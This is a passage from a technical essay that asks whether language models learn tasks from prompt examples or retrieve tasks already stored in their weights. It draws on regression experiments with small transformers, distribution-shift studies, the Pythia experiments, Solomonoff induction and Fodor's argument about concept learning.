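A small constant error is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the ideal predictor's error is 1/k and the transformer's is 1/k + 0.02, where k is the number of examples. To reach an error of 0.1, the ideal predictor needs 10 examples and the transformer needs 13. To reach 0.03, they need 34 and 100. Joo and Klabjan argue that this growing inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning, but their proof assumes that the gap never disappears. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) also fits language models' errors with a Bayesian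 curve plus a constant floor. In that paper, the same task description was worth 17 examples by one reasonable method and 9.2 by another, which shows how uncertain estimates from a flat curve can be.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of plateau apart by comparing performance on training tasks and new ones. A stored-task predictor keeps improving on stored tasks and plateaus only on new ones, while an imperfect fitting procedure should plateau at about the same level on both. This comparison is easy with small transformers, but it requires knowing which tasks are new, so the problem of unknown training data returns.

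The effect of dimension is harder to explain by selection. Garg and colleagues' transformer had almost no error left after 20 examples of functions with 20 coefficients, exactly the number least squares needs. A stored list that covered the whole family finely enough could produce the same dependence on dimension, but it would be too large for any model to store. With 1,000 possible values for each of *d* coefficients, the list would have M = 1,000^d entries, so ln M would also grow in proportion to *d*, but eight coefficients would already require 10²⁴ entries.

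*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3 models up to 49 points from random functions of one to four variables. It compared their errors with those of Gaussian-process regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves, and those of a rule that copies the output of the nearest input. The models' errors approached those of the regression and were well below those of the copying rule. The number of variables made no noticeable difference.

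These comparisons are less informative than they look. In the settings Akata and colleagues report, the noise had the same variance as the function's values. A copied output contains noise, so copying even a perfect neighbour would give an average error of about 0.036, the same as always answering zero. Knowing the function exactly would only reduce the error to about 0.025, which left little room for a difference between one variable and four to appear. In addition, Gaussian-process regression predicts with a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, so a model that averaged several similar examples could come close to it.

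Matching individual predictions is a stricter test than matching an average error. In the regression experiments, Akyürek and colleagues used this test to show that small transformers agreed with least squares even where many functions fitted the examples. For language models, Ghosh, Das and colleagues used fine-tuning as the reference learner (*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026). They wrote artificial grammars that generate strings of symbols, then gave the same strings to 18 open models of up to 13 billion weights, either in a prompt or as training data. They tested whether a model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

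Both curves rose with more strings. Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. The models are unlikely to have stored these grammars, and whole strings hardly ever repeat. One example string in Ghosh and colleagues' paper has a probability of about one in eight million. But a model could have spotted many of the errors without learning the whole grammar. In the grammar the paper illustrates, 9 is always followed by 8, and 8 by 7, so a model could catch any change that broke one of these pairs by counting pairs of neighbouring digits.

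In-context learning was also much more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. It did worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same. A general algorithm that treated tokens as arbitrary symbols would have the same learning curve in each case. The model's procedure therefore depends on how well it already represents the tokens, which is expected if it fits the examples using features from pretraining.

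Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the two methods found the same strings easy or difficult. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of strings grew. They interpret this as a sign that the methods learn in increasingly different ways. However, fine-tuning was approaching a perfect score while most of the prompted models were not, and that gap alone could lower the correlation. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy, instead of at equal numbers of strings, would distinguish between the two explanations.

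## What failure under changed conditions shows

Someone who has learned to double numbers from examples below ten should be able to double 400. If a model can't, it may have picked up something narrower than the rule. Researchers can run this kind of test without knowing a model's training data, but what a failure shows depends on what they changed.

In the doubling case, the query differs from the examples in the same prompt. A whole prompt can also differ from anything in pretraining, because its inputs are unusual or its examples follow an unfamiliar rule. Only a difference from pretraining directly tests whether the model relies on stored tasks. A query unlike the examples can reveal that a model is looking up answers in the prompt, as in the earlier example of a line and a distant query, but a model that answers such a query correctly may still have selected a stored task.

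*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a regression task can be new. The test coefficients can be new draws from the training distribution, as in the main experiment by Garg and colleagues, or they can come from a different distribution. The inputs can also change while the tasks stay the same.

### A fitting procedure that fails on larger inputs

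Changing only the inputs can defeat a model that does fit tasks to examples. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* analyses a transformer with one linear attention layer. In a long prompt, the average of each output times its input approaches Λ′*w*, where *w* holds the true coefficients and Λ′ is the covariance matrix of the prompt's inputs, which records how much they vary. To recover *w*, the model has to undo Λ′, but its weights can only undo Λ, the covariance of the training inputs. Its prediction for a query *x* is therefore about

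ŷ = x · Λ⁻¹Λ′w.

If Λ′ equals Λ, the two matrices cancel and the prediction is right for any *w*, even one far from the training tasks, and for any query, even an unusual one. But if every input is three times as large as in training, Λ′ is nine times Λ and every prediction is nine times too large. The model fails because its weights contain a constant that no longer matches the inputs. It has no list of tasks to select from, so the failure can't be due to a task missing from such a list.

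Garg and colleagues found a similar weakness in larger transformers when they multiplied the inputs by three. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) tested one of their trained models on inputs with three times the usual variance, and a longer prompt could increase its error. Adjusting the attention temperature, which controls how strongly attention concentrates on the best-matching positions, reduced the problem. This adjustment adds no tasks to the weights, so the model must already have had a largely usable procedure. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) made transformers more robust by training them on inputs with a range of variances.

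*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) compared a transformer with the ideal Bayesian predictor for its training distribution. When the test coefficients changed, the two behaved similarly. When the inputs became larger, the transformer's performance degraded more than the ideal predictor's. The errors on new coefficients therefore came from the training prior and would affect any learner that had it, while the extra error on large inputs came from the way the transformer had implemented the method.

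### De Wynter's nine tasks

De Wynter applied the criterion to language models on a much larger scale. Suppose a learner *f* has seen examples from a distribution P and has an error of at most ε on them. De Wynter counts the task as learned only if, for any other distribution Q over the same inputs and a dataset E drawn from it,

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

In the in-context case, *f* is the model together with its prompt.

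The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. The inputs were mostly artificial strings, so that the models had to rely on the prompt. For each task, a program generated the strings by moving between states with fixed probabilities. De Wynter took the examples from one version of the program and the queries from five versions, in which the largest change to any probability was 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of the entries to guard against memorisation, so the expected score for a model that had learned the true rule was at most 95%.

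Prompts contained 0 to 100 examples. Some had only examples, while others added a description of the task, the code behind the strings, or instructions the model had refined. Chain-of-thought prompts included the steps leading to each answer.

| Task | Best average accuracy | Best conventional baseline | Characters per input, no shift → greatest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% | 40 → 179 |
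| Does the path visit every point of the graph once? | 89% | – | 695 → 851 |
| Is the vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 84% | 105 → 128 |
| Is the number of zeros even (parity)? | 80% | 95% | 18 → 17 |
| Do these moves complete the maze path? | 77% | – | 174 → 178 |
| Do these operations produce this stack? | 73% | 72% | 97 → 263 |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | – | 429 → 498 |
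| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% | 72% | 86 → 567 |
| What is the vending machine's balance? | 16% | – | – |

The accuracies are averages across models for the most successful type of prompt and number of examples. With more examples, accuracy generally rose and the differences between models narrowed. Accuracy fell as the queries became less like the examples. Chain-of-thought prompts gave the best results on four tasks, but accuracy also fell fastest with them. It dropped about 1.4 points per level of shift, or nearly six points from no shift to the greatest shift, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 points per level for the other main types of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompts fell 2.7 points per level.

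De Wynter also found large gaps between tasks that formal language theory puts in the same class. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can both find "abcabb" and check a route through a maze of limited size. Yet the models' best averages on these two tasks differed by 31 points. The reversal and stack tasks both need a machine with a stack for memory, and their scores differed by 12 points. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one, because models rely too much on incidental regularities in the examples.

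### How much the decline counts against learning

De Wynter presents the definition as a rewording of PAC learning, but in standard PAC learning the test inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose a learner always gets one input wrong, and only that one, and the input makes up a thousandth of P. Its error under P is only 0.1%, but it fails de Wynter's definition because some Q produces that input most of the time.

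Conventional methods have trouble with this requirement too. De Wynter trained decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and small neural networks on five of the tasks, and they got worse under shift on every task except parity, the only one of the five whose strings did not get longer. Decision trees learn from data and still fail this test, so failing it can't show that in-context learning isn't learning.

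Longer strings make a task harder even for someone who knows the rule. If a model needs one step per character and gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will answer correctly for 92% of strings with 86 characters but only 57% of strings with 567. Most of these tasks are also textbook problems that were probably in the models' pretraining data. A model that had selected a stored reversal task would have the same difficulty with long strings, so the decline doesn't favour selection over learning.

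Chain-of-thought prompts may seem more sensitive to changed conditions because they led to more unreadable answers. De Wynter counted an answer in the wrong format as an error. With five chain-of-thought examples, average accuracy at finding "abcabb" was 24%, although guessing would give about 50%, so many of the responses must have been unusable. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, but de Wynter's sample solution for this task uses more than a dozen words per character, so an answer in that style to a 179-character string would need over 2,000 tokens. De Wynter excluded failures caused by running out of tokens from the aggregate figures, so the limit may explain only part of the decline. But when de Wynter ignored all unreadable answers, the extra sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts became hard to see. De Wynter regards this as a reason to count such answers. They are real failures,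 but they don't show that the model had the wrong rule.

The gaps between related tasks are less surprising than they sound, because tasks in the same formal class can differ widely in how hard they are to learn or carry out. An automaton needs two states to compute parity and seven to find "abcabb". To check a route through a maze, it first has to store the maze, which takes a separate state for nearly every possible layout.

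Some of de Wynter's other results are more direct evidence of what the examples contribute. When every example shown to GPT-4o had the same label, average accuracy was no lower than usual. Such examples never contrast the two classes, so a good part of the performance probably came from the task description and from pretraining. But when de Wynter replaced the description with random words, accuracy started low and largely caught up on several tasks by 50 or 100 examples. Peak accuracy matched that of the ordinary prompts on parity, at 80%, and nearly matched it on finding "abcabb", so the models must have taken those tasks from the examples.

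Tong and colleagues offer a possible explanation for that recovery. They consider instructions that never accompanied the task in pretraining, such as a request from a speaker of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply". In their theory, a single unfamiliar instruction misleads the model by a fixed amount, even if the prompt repeats it, while each new example adds evidence for the right task. But if every example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, the misleading evidence can grow too. De Wynter's results follow this pattern: models recovered from a nonsensical description, but when the worked steps in each example were also nonsense, average accuracy was only 23%, largely because many answers were unreadable.

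The four models date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter excluded reasoning models because their built-in chains of thought could not be controlled, and expects them to do better on these tasks but remain brittle and inconsistent. That is a conjecture, so we can't conclude from the study how far the pattern extends to current models.

### Fitting the closest familiar family

With small transformers, researchers can change the rule itself and know that the new rule was absent from training. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers of the same size as Garg and colleagues' on mixtures of function families. A transformer trained on both ordinary linear functions and functions with only two non-zero coefficients did almost as well on each family as a transformer trained on that family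 alone, and it needed hardly any extra examples to select the family.

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a transformer on straight lines and waves, then tested it on weighted sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated the sum, but when both parts mattered they were erratic and did not follow the examples. The transformer also predicted poorly on waves with extreme frequencies, though it did reasonably well on moderately rare ones. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The researchers suggest that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on any general ability to extrapolate.

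The sums are hard for the composition view to explain, since the transformer had learned both parts but couldn't add them. But it had never trained on a sum of any kind, whereas ordinary text constantly combines operations. The ideal predictor doesn't give a prediction for the sums either. Because the outputs contained no noise and no line or wave fits the examples exactly, every training function has a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule can't rank them. Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar results with noise, though, so the absence of noise can't be the whole explanation.

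In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer on linear functions of 20 variables, another on linear functions of the squares of those variables, and a third on small neural networks, then tested each on the other families. As the prompt grew, each transformer's error approached that of a conventional model from its own training family, fitted by gradient descent to the examples in the prompt. For instance, when given enough examples of a quadratic function, the transformer trained on linear functions had about the same error as a linear model fitted to those examples.

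The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also had a sharp peak in error at exactly 20 examples, the number of coefficients. Linear regression is known for this peak, and a case with two variables shows why it occurs. Suppose the true function is *a*² + *b*², and the examples are (1, 1) → 2 and (−1.1, −1) → 2.21. The inputs are nearly opposite, but the outputs are nearly equal. A linear function can fit both examples only with the coefficients −42.1 and 44.1, and for the query (1, −1) it predicts −86.2 instead of 2. With fewer examples, smaller coefficients are enough. With many more, no linear function fits them all, and the best fit has moderate coefficients again.

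A model that selected a stored function, or copied the outputs of similar examples, would have no such peak at 20 examples. This failure is therefore good evidence that the transformers were fitting coefficients to the prompt, and equally good evidence that they could fit only the kinds of function they had trained on. The error rate alone would not have supported either conclusion.

Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three families and tested it on four new ones, including square roots and cubic functions. It did about as well as the best of the three specialised transformers. They interpret this as the model choosing the family that best fits the prompt. However, the best specialist was always the transformer trained on neural networks, so a model that used its neural-network procedure for every unfamiliar prompt would have given the same result.

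They support their interpretation with a theorem about the mixture model from *Dual Operating Modes*. If two groups of training tasks have typical inputs that match the prompt equally well, the group with the lower error on the examples gains weight relative to the other, whatever function produced the examples. A closer match between inputs also adds weight, which is why the first few examples favoured the wrong group in the earlier table of slopes.

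In another experiment, a hidden linear function sorted inputs into numbered bins, each labeled with an arbitrary token. After training on a wide enough range of labels, a transformer could use labels it had never seen. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, training on more labels didn't help, even though the right label usually appeared in the prompt. The transformer could learn new labels only if it already had a way to fit the rule that defined the bins.

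The evidence from language models is weaker. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B tasks such as finding a word's antonym and spelling it backwards. For "hot", the right output would be "dloc", but the model was more likely to reverse the query itself and produce something like "toh". This error is more informative than a random one because it shows that the model picked up one familiar operation from the examples and missed the other.

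In a second test, a random linear rule assigned words to ten labels based on the model's internal representations of them. Llama 3 8B scored about 10%, no better than guessing, but did much better when it only had to look up repeated pairs. Wang and colleagues showed that a small transformer could do this kind of task after training on it, but they did not give a conventional classifier the same prompt in this comparison. Llama 3 8B represents each word with 4,096 numbers, so a random rule has tens of thousands of unknown coefficients, and a few hundred examples may not be enough for any learner without special preparation.

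### Outside the range of training

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict Wang and colleagues. The study trained transformers on linear functions of ten variables, with coefficient vectors of length one that all lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When this angle was small, the transformers did well on functions within it and badly on those outside. Once it reached about 120°, they did almost equally well in every direction, including the opposite one. With noisy outputs, the angle had to reach about 135°.

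The ideal Bayesian predictor for the training tasks can't do this, because it gives no weight to vectors outside the range. The transformers beat it on distant tasks even when the range was only 45°, so they had evidently not adopted the exact prior of their training data. Raventós and colleagues found the same when they varied the number of tasks. But in ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given one, so the transformers needed to train on most of the space before they could handle the rest.

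The two studies are compatible because Goddard and colleagues changed only the coefficients, while Wang and colleagues changed the form of the function. A transformer can sometimes fit parameters outside its training range without being able to fit a new kind of rule. It can also fail on new parameters. In *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) trained a model on arithmetic of the form *z* = *ax* + *by*. The model could solve tasks it had partly learned but did not extrapolate to unseen ones.

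Failing outside the range can also be the price of doing better inside it. With short prompts, Goddard and colleagues' specialised transformers were more accurate than least squares on the kinds of task they had trained on, because they started with stronger expectations. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* analyses a related trade-off. For an ideal predictor, the bound on the remaining uncertainty about a task θ* after *T* observations contains the term

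C · log(1/π(θ*)) / T,

where π(θ*) is the prior density at the true task and C is a constant. The logarithm indicates roughly how much evidence the examples must supply to overcome the prior. The table compares a normal prior with a heavy-tailed one (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), both scaled to a variance of one.

| Distance of the task from the centre | log(1/π), normal prior | log(1/π), heavy-tailed prior |
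|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

A heavy-tailed training distribution includes more extreme tasks, so a model needs far fewer examples to identify one. But a limited sample of training tasks represents such a distribution less well, so generalising from it is harder. Transformers trained on regression showed both effects. With unlimited training tasks, heavier tails made them worse on tasks near the centre and better on distant ones, but the advantage on distant tasks disappeared when there were few training tasks.

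An ideal learner can therefore fail on an unusual task because it has seen too few examples. More examples will eventually correct the error, unless the task's prior is zero, as it was for tripling. A single accuracy score under shift can't separate these cases, but a learning curve can help, especially when compared with the curve of a reference learner that receives the same examples and starts from a known prior.

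De Wynter's baselines don't provide that comparison, because they trained on 2,000 examples and the language models saw at most 100. A classifier restricted to the same 100 examples would show how much of the decline under shift to expect from any learner. The individual errors would also help show which rule a model had learned. If a model failed at reversal mainly on long strings, it probably had the right rule but made mistakes applying it. If it accepted every string whose first and last symbols matched, it had learned a different rule and would make the same mistake on short strings.

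## Whether the distinction survives when training data covers almost everything

To prove that a model learned a task from its prompt, a researcher would have to show that the training data did not contain the task, related tasks, or the parts it could be built from. Nobody can do this for trillions of words. A search can find an exact sentence, but not every form a task might take. For example, a researcher checking for the rule "give the second item of a list" would have to find every text in which a writer referred back to the second of several things.

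Researchers usually have to guess at coverage, the extent to which the training data already contains a task, its family or its parts. Nearly complete coverage would raise a deeper problem, because "learning a task" and "selecting a task" may be the same process in a model that has already met every kind of task.

### What open training data can show

Most developers keep their training data private, but researchers can study the Pythia family of models, which have 14 million to 12 billion weights, together with the text used to train them. Niu and colleagues tested the whole family and point out that even with full access to the data, researchers can't rule out that a given task was in it. They cite a report that found test material from widely used benchmarks in training data, at levels of 1% to 45%. They also count a task as memorised if the training text contained only similar short word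 sequences, which are harder to search for than exact copies.

One experiment gave Pythia models prompts made of random tokens, which avoided the need to search the training data. In the simplest test, a prompt contained ten random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens, and then the first ten again, so the correct continuation was the target. Ten words drawn from a list of 10,000 can form 10⁴⁰ sequences, while ten trillion words of training text have only about 10¹³ places where one could start, so there is a negligible chance that a random sequence appeared in training. Every model with at least 410 million weights was right more than 98% of the time, compared with 5% for the model with 70 million.

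The content must have come from the prompt, but the task family was not new. Continuing a repeated string is prompt lookup, and training data covers it about as well as it can cover any task, because ordinary text constantly repeats names, phrases and quotations. The models did much worse on a rule about position. When the examples always gave the word in the same position out of four, the largest Pythia model scored 78% for the first word and 90% for the last, but only 22% for the second and 30% for the third. Copying one of the four words at random would score 25%.

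Even plain copying depended on which tokens the researchers used. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, adds common tokens to its list first, so Niu and colleagues used a token's place in the list as a rough measure of how common it was. In the largest model, copying accuracy tended to be lower for tokens later in the list, with a correlation of −0.76. They conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but isn't a symbolic algorithm that works whatever the symbols are. The model could still be using a general copying procedure, though. Rare tokens get less training, so a model may represent them less distinctly and mix them up when it copies. This might also explain why the models Ghosh and colleagues tested learned artificial grammars worst when the symbols were rare tokens.

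Web pages seldom contain lists of labelled film reviews, so it isn't obvious where a model would get practice at using the examples in a prompt. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that the practice comes from parallel structures in ordinary text, which are pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. For instance, one sentence in a passage about infant deaths mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and a later one begins "Infant mortality in 2013". The first phrase makes it easier to predict that a year will follow "in" in the second.

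To find such pairs, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this raised the log probability of the last token in the later phrase. For example, if the probability of "2013" rose from 2% to 3%, the score would be ln 1.5, about 0.41. To save computation, they trained on earlier phrases in groups of 128. In the highest-scoring pairs, they then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models of up to about 1.5 billion weights on the altered text.

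On nine simple tasks, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt, damaging parallel structures in the training data removed an average of 51% of the models' advantage over guessing. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens removed 1.5%. The models could still learn the tasks by fine-tuning, with the largest reaching 62.4%, compared with 62.1% after the random damage, so they had specifically become worse at using examples. In another run, Chen and colleagues left exact repetitions alone and damaged only the other parallel structures. The models still lost 38% of their advantage overall, and 82% on a task that only required copying the input, so practice with one kind of pattern apparently helps with others.

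The experiment may exaggerate how much the ability depends on these structures. The random tokens appeared exactly where a pattern would have continued, so the models could learn that patterns tend to break off, which isn't the same as never having seen the patterns. Chen and colleagues chose this method because skipping those tokens would have preserved whatever ability the models already had, and training new models from scratch was too expensive. The loss of ability was also smaller in larger models, at about half with 345 million weights and less than 40% in the two largest models.

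Chen and colleagues' method also suggests a way to measure coverage. They measured how much training on one phrase helped with another, so they didn't have to decide whether the two belonged to the same task. By that standard, coverage of a test task is always a matter of degree, since a few passages in the training data would help with it a great deal and many would help a little. However, the score also picks up mere association. One of their examples pairs "among Palestine" with "in Gaza". Both are prepositional phrases, but they also name places in the same region, and few people would call learning that association practice at a task.

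### A prior over every program

An ideal Bayesian learner only re-weights hypotheses it had at the start. This clearly limited the model with three stored arithmetic tasks, which could never arrive at tripling, but it is hard to see how it would limit a model with a long enough list of hypotheses.

Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, uses a list of all computer programs. As Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Universal Predictors*, a program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. The prior probability of a sequence *x* is

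M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*. To predict the next symbol, one divides the prior probability of the extended sequence by that of the sequence so far, as Bayes' rule requires. If a computable process generates the data and its shortest program is *K* bits long, the expected squared errors of all the predictions add up to at most *K* ln 2, however long the data continue.

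Suppose the shortest program for tripling is 40 bits long, which gives it a prior probability of about one in a trillion. With the noise from the earlier example, a pair that fits tripling but not a rival rule is 90 times as probable under tripling as under the rival (0.9 against 0.01). After seven such pairs, the odds favor tripling by more than 40 to 1, even if the rival began with all the remaining prior probability.

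If "selection" includes choosing from a list of every task a computer could carry out, then fitting a line, breaking a cipher and discovering a law of physics are all selection, and saying that language models only select is no longer informative. Grau-Moya and colleagues think one could see the in-context abilities of language models as a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". If so, the selection view and the learned-algorithm view would describe the same thing.

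Knowing that a learner considers every hypothesis tells us little about it until someone specifies the weights. The weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the difference in length between any two universal languages has a fixed limit, but that for a particular sequence the choice of language can make the difference as large as one likes. If tripling took 400 bits instead of 40, it would need 62 pairs instead of seven to overtake its rival. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a learner with a prior over such choices, which could learn from data which programs are likely, but that learner is also impossible to compute.

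The prior weight a language model gives each task depends on its training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that language models train on text written by people, which matches the tasks people care about, whereas a random program is unlikely to do anything useful. Two models whose priors both include every task could still need very different numbers of examples for the same task.

### Fodor's argument and the typewriter

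Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before language models. In works from 1975 and 1981, Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept. As Perfors (2012) summarises the argument in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, learning a concept would mean testing a hypothesis about it, and the learner could not represent that hypothesis without already having the concept. Fodor made an exception for concepts that people can build from others, but he thought most concepts with a word of their own are not like that, which would make even CARBURETOR and GRANDMOTHER innate.

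In the arithmetic example, the argument is that a model can't test whether the outputs are three times the inputs unless it can already represent tripling. But the argument would apply equally to people, so a critic who uses it to deny that language models learn in context has to accept that children don't learn concepts either.

Some cognitive scientists have drawn a similar conclusion from biology. The body makes a huge variety of antibodies in advance, and an infection multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to fit, which is a form of selection. Immunologists once thought the process was a kind of instruction, in which a foreign molecule moulded antibodies to fit its own shape. Perhaps learning will also turn out to be selection wherever scientists understand it well enough.

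However, the body doesn't keep a separate gene for each antibody. It makes them by joining a much smaller number of gene segments in random combinations. After an infection begins, the selected cells mutate, and those whose antibodies fit better multiply more. So although selection helps produce the final antibody, that antibody may not have been among those the body had when the infection started.

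Perfors similarly distinguishes a learner's latent hypothesis space, which contains everything it can represent, from its explicit space, which contains the hypotheses it is actually representing and comparing. Perfors compares the latent space to everything someone could type on an English typewriter with endless paper, and the explicit space to the pages typed so far. Someone could type *The Tempest* on any such typewriter, but nobody can read or edit that copy until it has been typed. In the same way, a learner can't use a hypothesis that is only in its latent space. Learning includes bringing the hypothesis into the explicit space as well as testing it.

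On this account, learning could never add anything to the latent space, and Perfors argues that it makes no sense to ask that it should. If a process added new hypotheses by following rules, those rules would define a larger space of everything it could add, and each new hypothesis would have been latent there all along. If it followed no rules, the hypotheses would appear at random, leaving nothing for a science of learning to explain. Fodor's point is therefore "true but trivial", because every learner has a latent space, and the interesting differences are in the size of that space and the strength of the prior.

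Perfors also doesn't accept that a new concept must be a combination of old ones. A learner can build a hypothesis from lower-level elements that aren't themselves concepts, just as a typist writes a play by pressing keys. Switching to a Cyrillic keyboard would let the typist produce documents that look entirely new. Some Bayesian models search at both levels at once, for instance by comparing different shapes of distribution and the parameters of each.

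The reply defends learning in general, but it doesn't determine whether a given task is learned or retrieved by a language model. The typewriter needs a filing cabinet before it resembles a language model. Translation into French is like a play that was already typed and filed, so the prompt only has to retrieve it. A slope of 2.92 that a transformer calculates from two examples is more like a page that nobody had typed before. Both were possible in advance and both come into use because of the prompt, so they differ in what the weights contained beforehand.

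Perfors also distinguishes whether a hypothesis is in the space from whether a learner can find it by an efficient search. A transformer processes a prompt through a fixed number of layers before it answers. It might be able to represent a rule, and follow it when told, but still be unable to find the rule from examples in that many steps. Liu and colleagues' experiment with hidden rules may be an example, since their models did much better once they were told the rule.

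### No real model covers everything

The argument from Solomonoff induction concerns a predictor that no one can build. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the next symbol is 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor and doing the opposite. But the predictor never learns the sequence, because it never assigns more than a 50% probability to the symbol that comes next.

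A trained transformer is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is always a computable task that it can't learn in context. The argument doesn't show that such tasks resemble the ones people care about. The obvious program for generating Putnam's sequence would have to include all the model's weights, which take up many billions of bits, so even Solomonoff's ideal learner might make billions of mistakes before it learned the sequence.

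Grau-Moya and colleagues tested how close ordinary networks come to the ideal of Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. Larger networks generally predicted better. Transformers trained this way also did slightly better on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not practised, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In other experiments, transformers trained directly on those tasks, or on a type of Markov sequence, did well at the training length but failed on sequences four times as long. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal, as Solomonoff induction is.

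A real model can also fail well inside the range of its training data. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average training loss is slightly above the best possible, by η bits per sequence. Suppose that a family of tasks makes up a fraction 1/C of the training distribution. Averaged over the tasks in that family, the predictor's total squared error exceeds that of an ideal specialist in the family by at most

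ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

A family can also be a single task. In that case the ideal specialist makes no error, and the formula limits the whole error.

| Share of the training distribution | Limit for an ideal predictor (η = 0) | Limit when η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 130 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 7,560 |

The ideal predictor makes only a few more errors on a rare task than on a common one. But if a predictor is slightly imperfect, the limit on its loss for a task that makes up a millionth of the training distribution is too high to guarantee anything about a prompt with 50 examples. Li and Teng prove that losses of roughly this size can occur. If one training sequence in a million begins a certain way, a model could guess at random for 10,000 steps after that opening and raise its average loss by only 0.01 bits, so training would do very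 little to correct it.

So a task can be in the training data without the model being able to select it. The result also makes covering a family of tasks more important than covering individual ones. A particular letter cipher might have a share far below one in a million, but if ciphers as a whole make up 1% of the distribution, the 8.9 in the first row applies to them on average. The predictor could still do badly on individual ciphers. Li and Teng's theorems concern abstract predictors, and nobody knows the shares of different tasks in a language model's training data. Still, the gap between the two columns would help explain how a model can do well on average but fail on unusual tasks.

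### A list and a rule that generates one

Even if "selection" can include everything, a model that stores its tasks one by one differs in practice from a model that stores a way to generate them, partly in how much it has to store. No model could hold a list of all the letter ciphers, but a procedure that fills in a cipher table from the prompt takes up the same space however many ciphers there are. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula uses this difference in size to predict which kind of predictor a network will adopt.

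A researcher can also tell the two models apart by their errors. A model with a list falls back on the stored task that fits best, as the stored-task predictor does. A model with a generating rule falls back on the best-fitting member of the family, as when Wang and colleagues' transformer fitted a linear function to quadratic data. Neither model can go beyond its list or family, and both are doing what Fodor would call confirming a hypothesis they could already represent.

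Even if the training data covers every task, learning and retrieval also differ in what would happen if one task were missing. The model that had stored only the slopes 2, 3 and 5 chose 3 when the examples pointed to about 2.92. If its developers had left the slope 3 out of training, it would have chosen 2. A model that had learned ridge regression from thousands of slopes would estimate about 2.92 either way. Its answer depends on the examples and on training with other tasks of the same kind, whereas the first model's answer depends on having met the task itself.

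On this account, "the model retrieved the task" means that the model would have failed if the task had been left out of training, not just that the task was in the data. A child who has seen every sum below ten can still have learned to add, if she would have been able to work out 4 + 3 without having seen it. Abedsoltan and colleagues could withhold tasks in this way with small transformers. Doing so with language models runs into the problem described at the start of this section, because someone would have to find everything that counts as the task before removing it.

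The answer also depends on how much one removes from the training data. Removing one slope doesn't affect the ridge-regression model, but removing all linear functions would probably leave it unable to fit any. The model learns the slope from the prompt and retrieves the linear family from its weights, so asking whether it learns or retrieves as a whole misses that it does both. Much of the disagreement between the selection view and the learned-algorithm view comes from using "task" sometimes for a single function and sometimes for a family of functions.

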